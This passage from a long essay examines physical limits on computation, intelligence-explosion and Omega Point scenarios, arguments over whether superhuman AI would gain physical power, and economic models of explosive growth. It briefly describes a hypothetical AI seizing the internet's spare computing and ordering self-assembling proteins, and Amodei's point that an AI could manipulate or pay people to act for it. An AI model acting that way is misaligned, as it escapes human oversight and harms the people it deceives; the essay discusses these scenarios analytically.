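Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build this machine. All its mass would have to become energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. So he also estimates how fast a computer made of ordinary matter could run. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and the computer could operate on each bit 10¹⁵ times a second, it would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

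For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit calculations per second. If each takes roughly a thousand elementary operations, and the hardware weighs about a kilogram, that makes 10¹⁸ operations per second per kilogram. The limit for ordinary matter is 10²² times higher, so it makes little difference that newer chips are several times faster. Closing that gap would take 73 doublings, and reaching the absolute limit would take 109. If exponential growth continued at one doubling every two years, chips would reach the first limit in about 150 years and the second in about 220.

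Heat would become a problem much sooner. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k_B T ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The erased information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so on the same assumptions it uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per elementary step, some 240,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

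If Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit at every step at room temperature, it would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could avoid this heat only by erasing very few bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett proved that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so require no minimum amount of energy, though in practice a computer still has to erase its errors.

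The Sun's total output could power the erasure of about 10⁴⁷ bits per second at room temperature. If a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, as Kurzweil estimated, and each calculation requires erasing a thousand bits, the Sun could power about 10²⁸ simulated brains, more than a billion billion for every person now alive. Known physics therefore allows matter to be transformed on a vast scale, even by a civilisation whose computers erase information as freely as present ones do.

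### Outward and inward explosions

Hutter describes how such a transformation would look to people who kept their bodies, whom he calls outsiders, and to minds running as software, whom he calls insiders. The insiders design better computers, and robots in factories build them. The outsiders soon become too slow to help and can only watch a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter".

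In an outward explosion, computers spread through more matter without becoming more efficient. Outsiders must compete with superior minds for resources, and probably have no choice but to flee. The frontier might eventually approach the speed of light, and then they could no longer outrun it. In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays fixed while the computers become more efficient, until they reach computronium. Outsiders would be much safer. For a while they could record the insiders and play the recordings back in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later they could measure only general properties, such as heat. Even a complete record might be useless to them, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

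The insiders might not notice an explosion either. If their virtual world sped up at the same rate as their minds, life would feel the same to them, and only the universe outside would seem to slow down. If the extra computing power went into more inhabitants, no individual would become faster. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be impossible to observe from either side. For outsiders, the rearranged matter could be the only lasting sign of it, and an inward explosion confined to one building would not transform a planet.

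Moravec imagined a civilisation, descended from all the life in the solar system, that spreads away from the Sun and turns lifeless matter into mind. Even at half the speed of light, its frontier would take about 200,000 years to cross the Milky Way. In his 1998 replies, Vinge mentioned a gentler scenario of Moravec's, in which traditional humans keep the Earth and ruthless competition prevails everywhere else. That would transform matter on a huge scale, but many people would still have the bodies they were born with.

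The futurist John Smart expects instead that advanced civilisations will turn inward, using ever smaller and denser structures until they end up in something like a black hole. He calls this the transcension hypothesis, which is different from Sandberg's Transcension. Smart offers it as a possible reason why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations.

The speed of light gives fast minds a reason to stay compact. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, which would feel like twelve hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. A message from the Sun to the Earth would seem to take almost sixteen years. A mind spread over the solar system would therefore be more like a society of separate minds exchanging slow messages.

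But Lloyd's limit weakens the case for compressing a computer into a black hole. The maximum number of operations per second depends only on energy, so a kilogram of matter can perform no more of them as a black hole than it can spread through a litre. Compression only lets the parts communicate faster. A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and whether it could compute at all depends on physics that nobody yet understands. Matter can fall into a black hole without breaking any known law, so Smart's scenario is mostly a transformation of matter. It would be an escape from physical law only if minds came out in another universe, and there is no evidence for that.

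### Tipler's Omega Point

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began. A mind would have to find a way around this limit to think infinitely many thoughts.

One idea is to keep speeding up, like the AIs in Solomonoff's toy model. If a computer's first step took one second and each later step took half as long as the one before, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. But by Lloyd's formula, halving the time a step takes doubles the energy it needs. The 170th step would need more energy than a kilogram of matter contains, and the 350th would need more than all the ordinary matter in the observable universe contains.

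Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that life might continue forever on a finite store of energy in a universe that keeps expanding. Vinge's essay cites Dyson's paper and a book by Tipler and John Barrow in its passage on immortality. According to *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman later argued against Dyson that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. Reversible computing does not solve the problem because erasing information is not reversible, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013).

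Tipler told the science writer John Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that Dyson's paper made him wonder whether life could survive for ever in a universe that collapses. His scenario begins with a closed universe, which has a finite size, stops expanding and then shrinks towards a final singularity. As it shrinks, the energy available to its inhabitants grows without limit, so they can think faster and faster. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, calculates that light would cross the universe infinitely many times before the end. The inhabitants could therefore have infinitely many experiences in a finite time.

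This works only if every part of the universe can stay in contact with every other part, so there can be no event horizons. In the mathematics Tipler uses, a final singularity without horizons is a single point, which he calls the Omega Point. To keep horizons from forming, intelligent life would have to spread through the whole universe and steer its collapse.

The last minds would also know enough to recreate everyone who had ever lived in complete detail, according to *The Physics of Immortality*, a London Review of Books review of Tipler's 1994 book. This would bring back the dead only if a perfect copy of a person counts as that person, so Tipler's resurrection depends on the pattern view and faces the same objection that two copies could exist.

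Tipler claims to have proved that the laws of physics require this. If the universe expanded for ever, he argues, black holes would evaporate completely and destroy the information inside them, which quantum mechanics forbids. The universe must therefore end before that happens. If its final singularity had event horizons, the universe's entropy, a measure of disorder, would have to fall towards zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. He concludes that the final singularity can have no horizons, so life must survive to remove them.

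The first step is doubtful. Lloyd describes work in string theory suggesting that an evaporating black hole releases its information, in altered form, in its radiation. If that is correct, black holes can evaporate without breaking any physical law, and the universe does not have to end. Tipler rejects string theory, so he would not accept this. But his proof would still depend on all its assumptions holding in conditions nobody has tested, and the survival of life is such a surprising conclusion that it would be more natural to suspect one of the assumptions is wrong.

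### Whether the universe will collapse

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They attribute this to dark energy, an unknown influence that acts against the pull of gravity. If dark energy keeps its present strength, the universe will expand forever and the collapse that Tipler's proposal requires will never happen. Life could not spread through the whole universe either, because a signal sent today would never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away.

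Tipler had predicted a period of acceleration, but he expected it during the contraction. He told Horgan this was "The worst mistake of my life!" He now believes that future life will be able to control dark energy and so cause the collapse. His theory therefore depends on life reversing the expansion of the universe through a mechanism that nobody has observed.

A team at Yonsei University in Seoul claimed in 2025 that the universe's expansion is not accelerating. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) report that it is. Whether the acceleration will continue is less certain. Measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, suggest that dark energy has been changing over time. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes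 through the DESI Portal* (2026) puts the strength of the evidence at 3.1 to 3.3 standard deviations after recent corrections to the supernova data. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a signal that strong about once in 500 to 1,000 tries. Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

Weakening dark energy could eventually let the universe collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one model of it to the data and found a 93.8 per cent probability that the expansion will reverse. The figure assumes that his model is right and depends on the range of values he allowed for its parameters. In the version that fits the data best, the universe does not collapse. That version also requires a very precise starting condition that he cannot explain. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse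 a "remote possibility", which seems a fairer description of the evidence as a whole.

Tipler's scenario needs more than a collapse. It needs a closed universe, whereas Gialamas's calculation assumes that space is flat. It also needs a universe that ends without event horizons, and nearly all closed universes would end with them. Tipler's *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography* cites a result that closed universes ending in a single point have "measure zero", meaning that a closed universe picked at random would have zero probability of being one of them. He takes this as a sign that life must be there to guide the collapse.

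Physicists have no tested theory of the last moments of a collapsing universe, so they cannot prove that infinite computation is impossible then. But known physics provides no way to achieve it, to signal faster than light, or to leave the universe.

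## Does superhuman intelligence bring physical power?

Known physics would let a civilisation turn much of the solar system into computers, but somebody would still have to build them. Forecasters often get from a superhuman mind to a rebuilt world by an argument with three premises:

1. People create a superhuman intelligence.
2. It solves the design problems of advanced technology, including nanotechnology, which here means machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule.
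3. It builds what it has designed, and builds it quickly.

The conclusion is that human bodies and the matter around them soon change completely.

Kevin Kelly's 2008 essay *Thinkism*, published in The Technium, quotes a version of this argument with a timetable. In that version, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how artificial proteins fold, then emails rush orders to laboratories that make proteins. A courier delivers the proteins two days later, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a device that can build better nanotechnology.

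Part of this has come true without any superhuman mind. Biologists now use one specialised program, AlphaFold, to predict how proteins fold, and another, AlphaProteo, to design new ones. But nobody has used these programs to build a self-assembling factory. It is much harder to predict how thousands of proteins will behave together than to predict the shape of one, and people mostly find out by experiment.

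The argument also omits the premise that a mind able to rebuild the Earth in a week, or the people directing it, would choose to do so.

### Superintelligence without nanotechnology

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Nick Bostrom compared two worlds. One has nanotechnology, including a nearly universal assembler, but no superintelligence. The other has superintelligence but no nanotechnology.

Bostrom expected the world with only nanotechnology to progress very fast by ordinary standards, but without a singularity. He thought people could make almost anything they could specify, but would still have to design complicated machines and medical instruments themselves. He expected it to take several years for nanotechnology to produce most goods. Vinge also expected no singularity, but thought progress would level off, as in his other forecasts of a world without superhuman minds.

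Bostrom thought a singularity might still happen in the world with only superintelligence. Much that matters could change radically and quickly, especially if thoughts and experiences count, even though nobody would convert the whole planet into computing hardware within days.

This second world shows that the conclusion about bodies and matter does not follow from the first premise. Everything in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and both of Vinge's claims could be true there, while people went on living in the same bodies and houses and reading news full of discoveries they could not understand.

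Bostrom did not expect either world to last. He thought nanotechnology would soon supply computers more powerful than the brain, on which people could develop AI or run copies of outstanding human brains. Conversely, he wrote that a superintelligence, "it seems, should be able to quickly develop nanotechnology". He gave no further argument for this remark, which covers both the second and third premises. How long the second world would last depends on how many experiments nanotechnology needs, what equipment they require, and who controls it.

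### Friction, institutions and experiments

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, wrote that a simple "resistive term" can always make a singularity non-singular. A swing is a good illustration. In the textbook equation for small swings, someone who keeps pushing a frictionless swing in time with its natural rhythm makes it go higher without limit. With friction, the size of the swing levels off at

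A = F/(cω)

where F is the strength of the push, ω is its frequency and c measures the friction. Any friction at all makes A finite, but halving the friction doubles it. So Benford was right that resistance prevents infinity, which Vinge had never predicted anyway. The argument does not show how large the change would be before resistance stopped it.

Benford's examples of resistance were technical glitches, failures of power and support, and other people. He argued that a small group that took off beyond everyone else's view would still need basic necessities and protection from an envious and outraged majority, so its command of physical power would depend on dealing with the rest of humanity. Vinge replied that the superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure. Neither man said how long this would take, but a new chip factory alone takes years to build.

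Dependence on humans may also restrain a superhuman mind less than Benford claimed. Dario Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that an AI could manipulate people, or simply pay them, to act for it in the physical world. People already do a great deal for others they have never met. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but here he is describing a danger of his own product. His argument weakens Benford's claim more than it supports the third premise, since builders hired by an AI would still work at their usual speed.

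The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before redesigning their work enough to become visibly more productive. He thought physical change would take time unless mature robotics and nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence.

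More thought the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and that a handful would make little difference. This part of his argument is weaker now, because developers can run as many copies of a finished AI model as their computers can handle. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even without their greater ability, a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much work as ten million people in the same hours, and they would never need to sleep.

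Kelly's objection would apply however many copies there were. He says that if a superhuman AI appeared one day in 2045, "not much" would happen the next day. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", and says it confuses intelligence with work. No mind could discover how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers do not contain enough data. Somebody has to do the experiments, which can go no faster than the cells metabolise. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider.

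An AI could instead experiment on a simulated cell, which can run faster than a real one. Kelly points out that checking the simulation's accuracy requires comparing it with a real cell, at the cell's pace. That is true of a new simulation, but once researchers have validated it, they can use it for many questions without repeating the slow comparison for every experiment.

Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, and his argument is convincing against a transformation within days. But it doesn't support his advice to readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. Most of the experiments he cites take days, months or years, which is extremely slow for a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one but still short enough to fit within a human lifetime.

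He also underestimates how much people have failed to notice in data they already have. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses. Biologists have known about it since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinkers might have seen this much sooner.

### How much more intelligence helps

Economists ask how much an extra worker or an extra machine would add to output when everything else stays the same. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence, and lists five things that could limit its returns:

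- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow, materials harden and people answer letters when they are ready.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than the accelerators can test.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could forecast them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people restrict what researchers may do.
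- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He thinks intelligence would at first run into the other limits and then gradually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow test on live animals. Only physical laws would be impossible to get around. He therefore rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds or days, which he calls "the Singularity", and the idea that it would add very little.

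Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years' worth in that time, yet "very skeptical" of 100 years' worth in a single year. This looks inconsistent, because both would mean progress at a hundred times the usual rate or more. The explanation is that he thinks experiments impose a delay rather than a top speed. A simple formula for the idea is

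T = D + N/s

where T is the time that N years' worth of ordinary progress would take, D is the unavoidable delay, and s is how much faster everything else goes. Suppose the delay is four years and everything else speeds up a thousandfold. A hundred years' worth of progress then takes 4.1 years, and a thousand years' worth takes 5. The delay rules out a transformation overnight but makes little difference over a decade.

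The formula assumes that researchers can do most of the work in parallel. Twenty laboratories can test twenty unrelated drugs in the time that one laboratory takes to test one. But if each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra laboratories don't help. If a thousand years' worth of discoveries required ten successive rounds of four years each, they would take 40 years. Amodei thinks that many major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, though he presents this as a guess. His optimism relies heavily on it.

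Some readers think even Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, and Amodei does not claim to be, but uncertainty about whether a bottleneck is permanent is a poor reason to expect it to disappear quickly.

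In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Kording and Marinescu model the more pessimistic view mathematically. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which someone could do remotely, and physical tasks. They argue that the two are complements, so each is of limited use without the other, just as a better recipe improves a meal only if somebody cooks it.

A simple case of the kind of formula they use shows what this implies. Let P be physical production and I be intelligence production, and let total output be

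Y = 2/(1/P + 1/I)

If both equal 1, output is 1. Keep P at 1 and multiply I by ten, and output rises to 1.82. Multiply I by a thousand and output is 1.998. However much intelligence the economy adds, output never reaches 2. If the two were good substitutes instead, the result would be completely different. In another formula from the same family,

Y = ((√P + √I)/2)²

a thousandfold increase in I raises output 266 times.

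Kording and Marinescu think complements are the more realistic case, and they cite evidence that additional researchers have contributed less and less to economic growth. They also expect robots to improve much more slowly than software. But the ceiling in the first formula is 2P, so it would rise if AI could also increase physical production by multiplying robots and factories.

### A theorem, a drug and a robot

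In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

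Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. AI had identified the protein the drug blocks and helped design the molecule. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

Finding the molecule was a small part of the drug's expected development time. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years later. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, finding the molecule took 18 months. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after this stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".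 If an AI had found the molecule instantly, patients would get the drug about a year and a half sooner.

Biology causes only part of the delay in testing a drug. Insilico's timetable for Phase 3 allows 26 months to recruit 320 patients at about 50 hospitals and clinics. The last patient to join then takes the drug or a placebo for a year. After that, the timetable allows about a month for the first results, three months to apply for approval, and six months for regulators to decide. Of these four years, only the year of treatment is due to the speed of living things, the limit Kelly described. Most of the rest is the institutional delay that More described, which more clinics or quicker regulators could shorten.

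A better drug could shorten it too. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a difference. The number needed usually falls with the square of the effect. If a drug worked three times as well, a trial could measure its benefit as reliably with a ninth of the patients, or about 36 instead of 320, though researchers might still want more to look for rare side effects. The first mRNA vaccines against Covid won approval in nine months.

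No trial has yet shown that rentosertib works this well. Insilico Medicine reports that in an earlier trial with 71 patients, the 18 who took the highest single daily dose could on average breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. That is encouraging, but 18 patients is a very small group. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) finds that AI-discovered drugs have succeeded more often than traditional ones in the first phase of testing, but may not keep this advantage in later phases. One AI-discovered drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial.

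*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that general-purpose language models can control robots too. It tested the models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

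These are impressive results for programs that mostly learned from text and images, but running a factory without people is much harder. If a job had twenty steps and a robot succeeded at each 96 per cent of the time, it would complete all twenty without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time. It could often try again after dropping a part, but not after welding one in the wrong place.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the second premise, but only for problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI working on such a problem can try an idea, find the error and try another without waiting for anything outside the data centre. The proof is hardly evidence for the third premise, because a proof doesn't have to be manufactured. Medicine and robotics still involve patients, hospitals and motors, and AI has sped up some stages of that work much more than others.

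The contrast is less informative about the next fifty years. Insilico found rentosertib with the AI of around 2020, which was far weaker than today's, so the drug's progress is a poor guide to what a superhuman biologist could discover. A four-year delay also matters little to a forecast of transformation by 2060, though it matters greatly to a forecast of one within days. The longer forecast depends more on whether machines can take over the physical work.

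### Machines that build machines

A factory that makes cars does not make more factories or more workers. If robots could mine the materials, build the factories and assemble more robots, physical production could grow the way a population does. Forethought, the organisation that proposed the three types of intelligence explosion, calls this an industrial explosion. Its 2025 paper *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages.

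In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by telling an untrained person how to install a machine. Forethought's researchers think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together could copy themselves about once a year using present physical technology. In the third, production shifts to nanotechnology.

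*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure for the second stage by a different method. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. He replaces the human workers in the tables with robots and computers. He then uses John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which a network of industries can grow when it reinvests everything it makes, and finds that output could double roughly every year.

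The result surprises people because today's economy grows so slowly. Binder argues that growth is slow because new factories are of little use without new workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the shortage of workers, and they might also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would save $5,040 a week and pay for itself in about six weeks, ignoring electricity and repairs.

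According to Binder, even a tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips would not slow the growth much, because they make up a small fraction of total output. When he includes the time it takes to build buildings, output still doubles in well under two years.

Ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold, so growth of that size takes about ten times the doubling time. For comparison, the table includes Robin Hanson's estimate for the present world economy, from Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, and a much faster case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

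| Doubling time | Case | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | The present world economy (Hanson) | 150 years |
| 2 years | Full automation without fossil fuels (Binder) | 20 years |
| 20 months | Full automation, with half of output reinvested (Binder) | 17 years |
| 1 year | Full automation, with everything reinvested (Binder) | 10 years |
| 1 week | The fastest case (Davidson and MacAskill) | 10 weeks |

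The first doublings would probably be slower, because the world has few capable robots and few machine tools to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If total physical output did the same and then doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in 4 + 2 + 8 = 14 years. Forethought's tenfold increase from AI-directed human labour would make the start much faster. But Binder, who assumes no new technology, expects total production to take several years to double.

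A thousandfold increase in output would transform matter on a planetary scale. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use grew in proportion to output, it would reach 20,000 terawatts, more than a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Long before then, an economy confined to the planet would have to use energy more efficiently or stop growing.

Doubling every week would be harder than doubling every year, since no existing factory can copy itself in a week. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about twenty minutes, so physics allows very small machines to reproduce fast. This somewhat supports the nanotechnology in Bostrom's comparison. But bacteria only make more bacteria, and nobody knows how to build a microscopic machine that reproduces as quickly and also makes computers or houses.

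Binder's estimate for ordinary robots is much better supported, but it assumes an AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots. In August 2026 he judged that existing systems were not close to this. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This criticism is reasonable, because input-output tables can show how fast a fully automated economy would grow but not whether anyone will fully automate one.

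Some jobs may resist automation for a long time. Binder replies that these jobs would limit production only later. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. His arithmetic is right as long as the displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs. If the last task were repairing the machines that make chips, retraining millions of people could take years.

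Binder's calculation assumes only machines that can do what people already do, with no runaway self-improvement and no new science. So the most carefully worked-out route to physical power does not depend on the first premise, and it could transform the planet's surface without superhuman intelligence. Superhuman minds would presumably speed it up by inventing better robots.

### Who would choose it

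Even a superintelligent machine that could gain physical power quickly would not necessarily want it. In his 1998 comment, Michael Nielsen doubted that very intelligent beings would necessarily try to take control, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might also occupy a niche that people do not compete for, much as humans and bacteria both flourish on Earth.

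Bostrom thought a superintelligence would keep the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and would gradually arrange matter to suit those values. His example of an absurd goal was turning the universe into the greatest possible number of park benches. On this view, the physical future depends on the first superintelligence's values. If it wanted to leave the Earth much as it is, its power over matter would help it do so.

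Binder argues that when the choice belongs to many owners and governments, competition would make restraint very difficult. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go up in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base and could produce more weapons. Even if both agreed to stop, every other country would be tempted to carry on, and Binder concludes that someone would.

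If full automation is possible, this argument is a good reason to expect more factories, but not a strong reason to expect people to leave their bodies. A country that refuses to automate may lose a war, but a country whose robots do the work and the fighting gains little by persuading its citizens to upload themselves. Some people would want to upload anyway, and others might feel they had to if uploads got better jobs or more political influence. Those reasons are separate from this argument, and the technology would have to exist first. Amodei expects AI to double the human lifespan and cure most diseases within a decade or so, but he thinks mind uploading will probably take longer, even with powerful AI.

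## The economic reading: an explosion of growth

Binder's self-copying factories do not require a superhuman mind. Many economists define the singularity as an acceleration of growth, whatever its cause, so their definition does not require one either. An early calculation of this kind concerned human population rather than machines, and the date it gave has just passed.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

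In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an equation in the journal Science that made the world's population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of past population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that a hyperbola fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ⁰·⁹⁹

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the end of the curve, at 2026.87.

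Most animals compete for food, so crowding slows population growth. Von Foerster's group reasoned that people can talk and cooperate, so a larger population might control its surroundings better and grow faster. In their fitted equation, the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population.

For 1960, τ is 66.87 and the formula gives 2.8 billion people. The true figure was about 3.0 billion. For 2020, τ is 6.87 and the formula gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the true figure of about 7.8 billion.

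The equation stayed accurate for longer than its reputation suggests. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, population was still above the equation's prediction. But the growth rate had peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and was already falling, while the equation required it to keep rising, to 14 per cent a year by 2020. By the end of the century, population had also fallen below the prediction. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

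Von Foerster wanted to draw attention to population growth and did not expect an infinite population, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* The paper called for a way to control birth rates. The last part of the curve is not believable, because the formula's doubling time is always about half the time remaining. From the middle of 2025, it had the population doubling in less than nine months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. On the day before doomsday, it gives 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each.

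The infinity therefore marks the latest date by which the equation must have stopped being true, but it doesn't show what will stop it or how early. In this case the equation failed about thirty years before that date because people had fewer children, even though there was more food per person than in 1960. The date is also uncertain, since Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent, ending around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

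For most of two thousand years, larger populations grew faster, as Kremer's model of people and ideas predicts. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that slower population growth broke the loop between people and ideas and "cancelled" the singularity. It adds that AI might revive it by letting money buy more researchers, without waiting for people to be born and educated.

### Hanson's three eras

Robin Hanson fits the same long history with a series of exponentials instead of a hyperbola. By his estimates, the world's output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Output grows at a steady rate within each era and never becomes infinite.

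The change from hunting to farming made economic growth about 280 times faster, and the change from farming to industry made it about 60 times faster again. A similar change now would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) estimates that each era multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one began. Growing by a factor of 300 takes just over eight doublings, or about 125 years at the industrial rate, so Hanson thought a new era might begin within the next century.

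He wrote that the data "weakly" suggest this, and his caution is justified. Two transitions give only two ratios, which differ by a factor of almost five. Nobody recorded the output of hunters, so the oldest figures come from estimates of population. The pattern also doesn't identify a cause, though Hanson has in mind machines cheap enough to replace human workers. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* explains that growth within any era depends on two opposing forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up.

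### What the machine would be worth

Good considered the economics of superhuman machines long before economists did. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, and Good suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes".

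That is £10¹⁷, more than 100,000 times the whole world's annual output in 1965. Good set the price so high because he thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He was not forecasting that output would grow to match. He also said that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might instead make people redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build it. On his figures, even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending that much.

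### How machines could restart the loop

Modern growth models start from a difference between ideas and things. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every factory in the world can use the same design for a better tractor. Ideas therefore let an economy get more out of all its machines and workers at once, and a richer economy can pay for more research. This loop has not led to explosive growth because research needs people, and rich countries do not turn extra income into extra people.

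Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what happens when machines take over some of the tasks. In one of their models, the outcome depends on a single number:

γ = σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ)

Here α is the share of production tasks that machines do, β is the share of research tasks they do, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they make discovery easier and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

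The formula describes one pass through the loop. The first fraction is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when ideas increase by 1 per cent. The second is the percentage by which ideas rise for each extra 1 per cent of machines. If γ is below 1, each pass produces a smaller increase than the one before, and the extra growth dies away. If γ is above 1, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky's chain reaction follows the same logic.

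Suppose that σ is 1 and that ideas are getting harder to find, with φ at −1, so that doubling the stock of ideas halves the number of new ones that the same research effort produces. If machines do half of all production and research tasks,

γ = 1/0.5 × 0.5/2 = 0.5

and there is no explosion. If they do three-quarters of both,

γ = 1/0.25 × 0.75/2 = 1.5

and there is one, although people still do a quarter of the work. The threshold in this case is two-thirds. So Hanson's objection that improvements get harder does not settle the matter, because enough automation can outrun the difficulty. (The published proof of the general result contained a mistake, but the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct one.)

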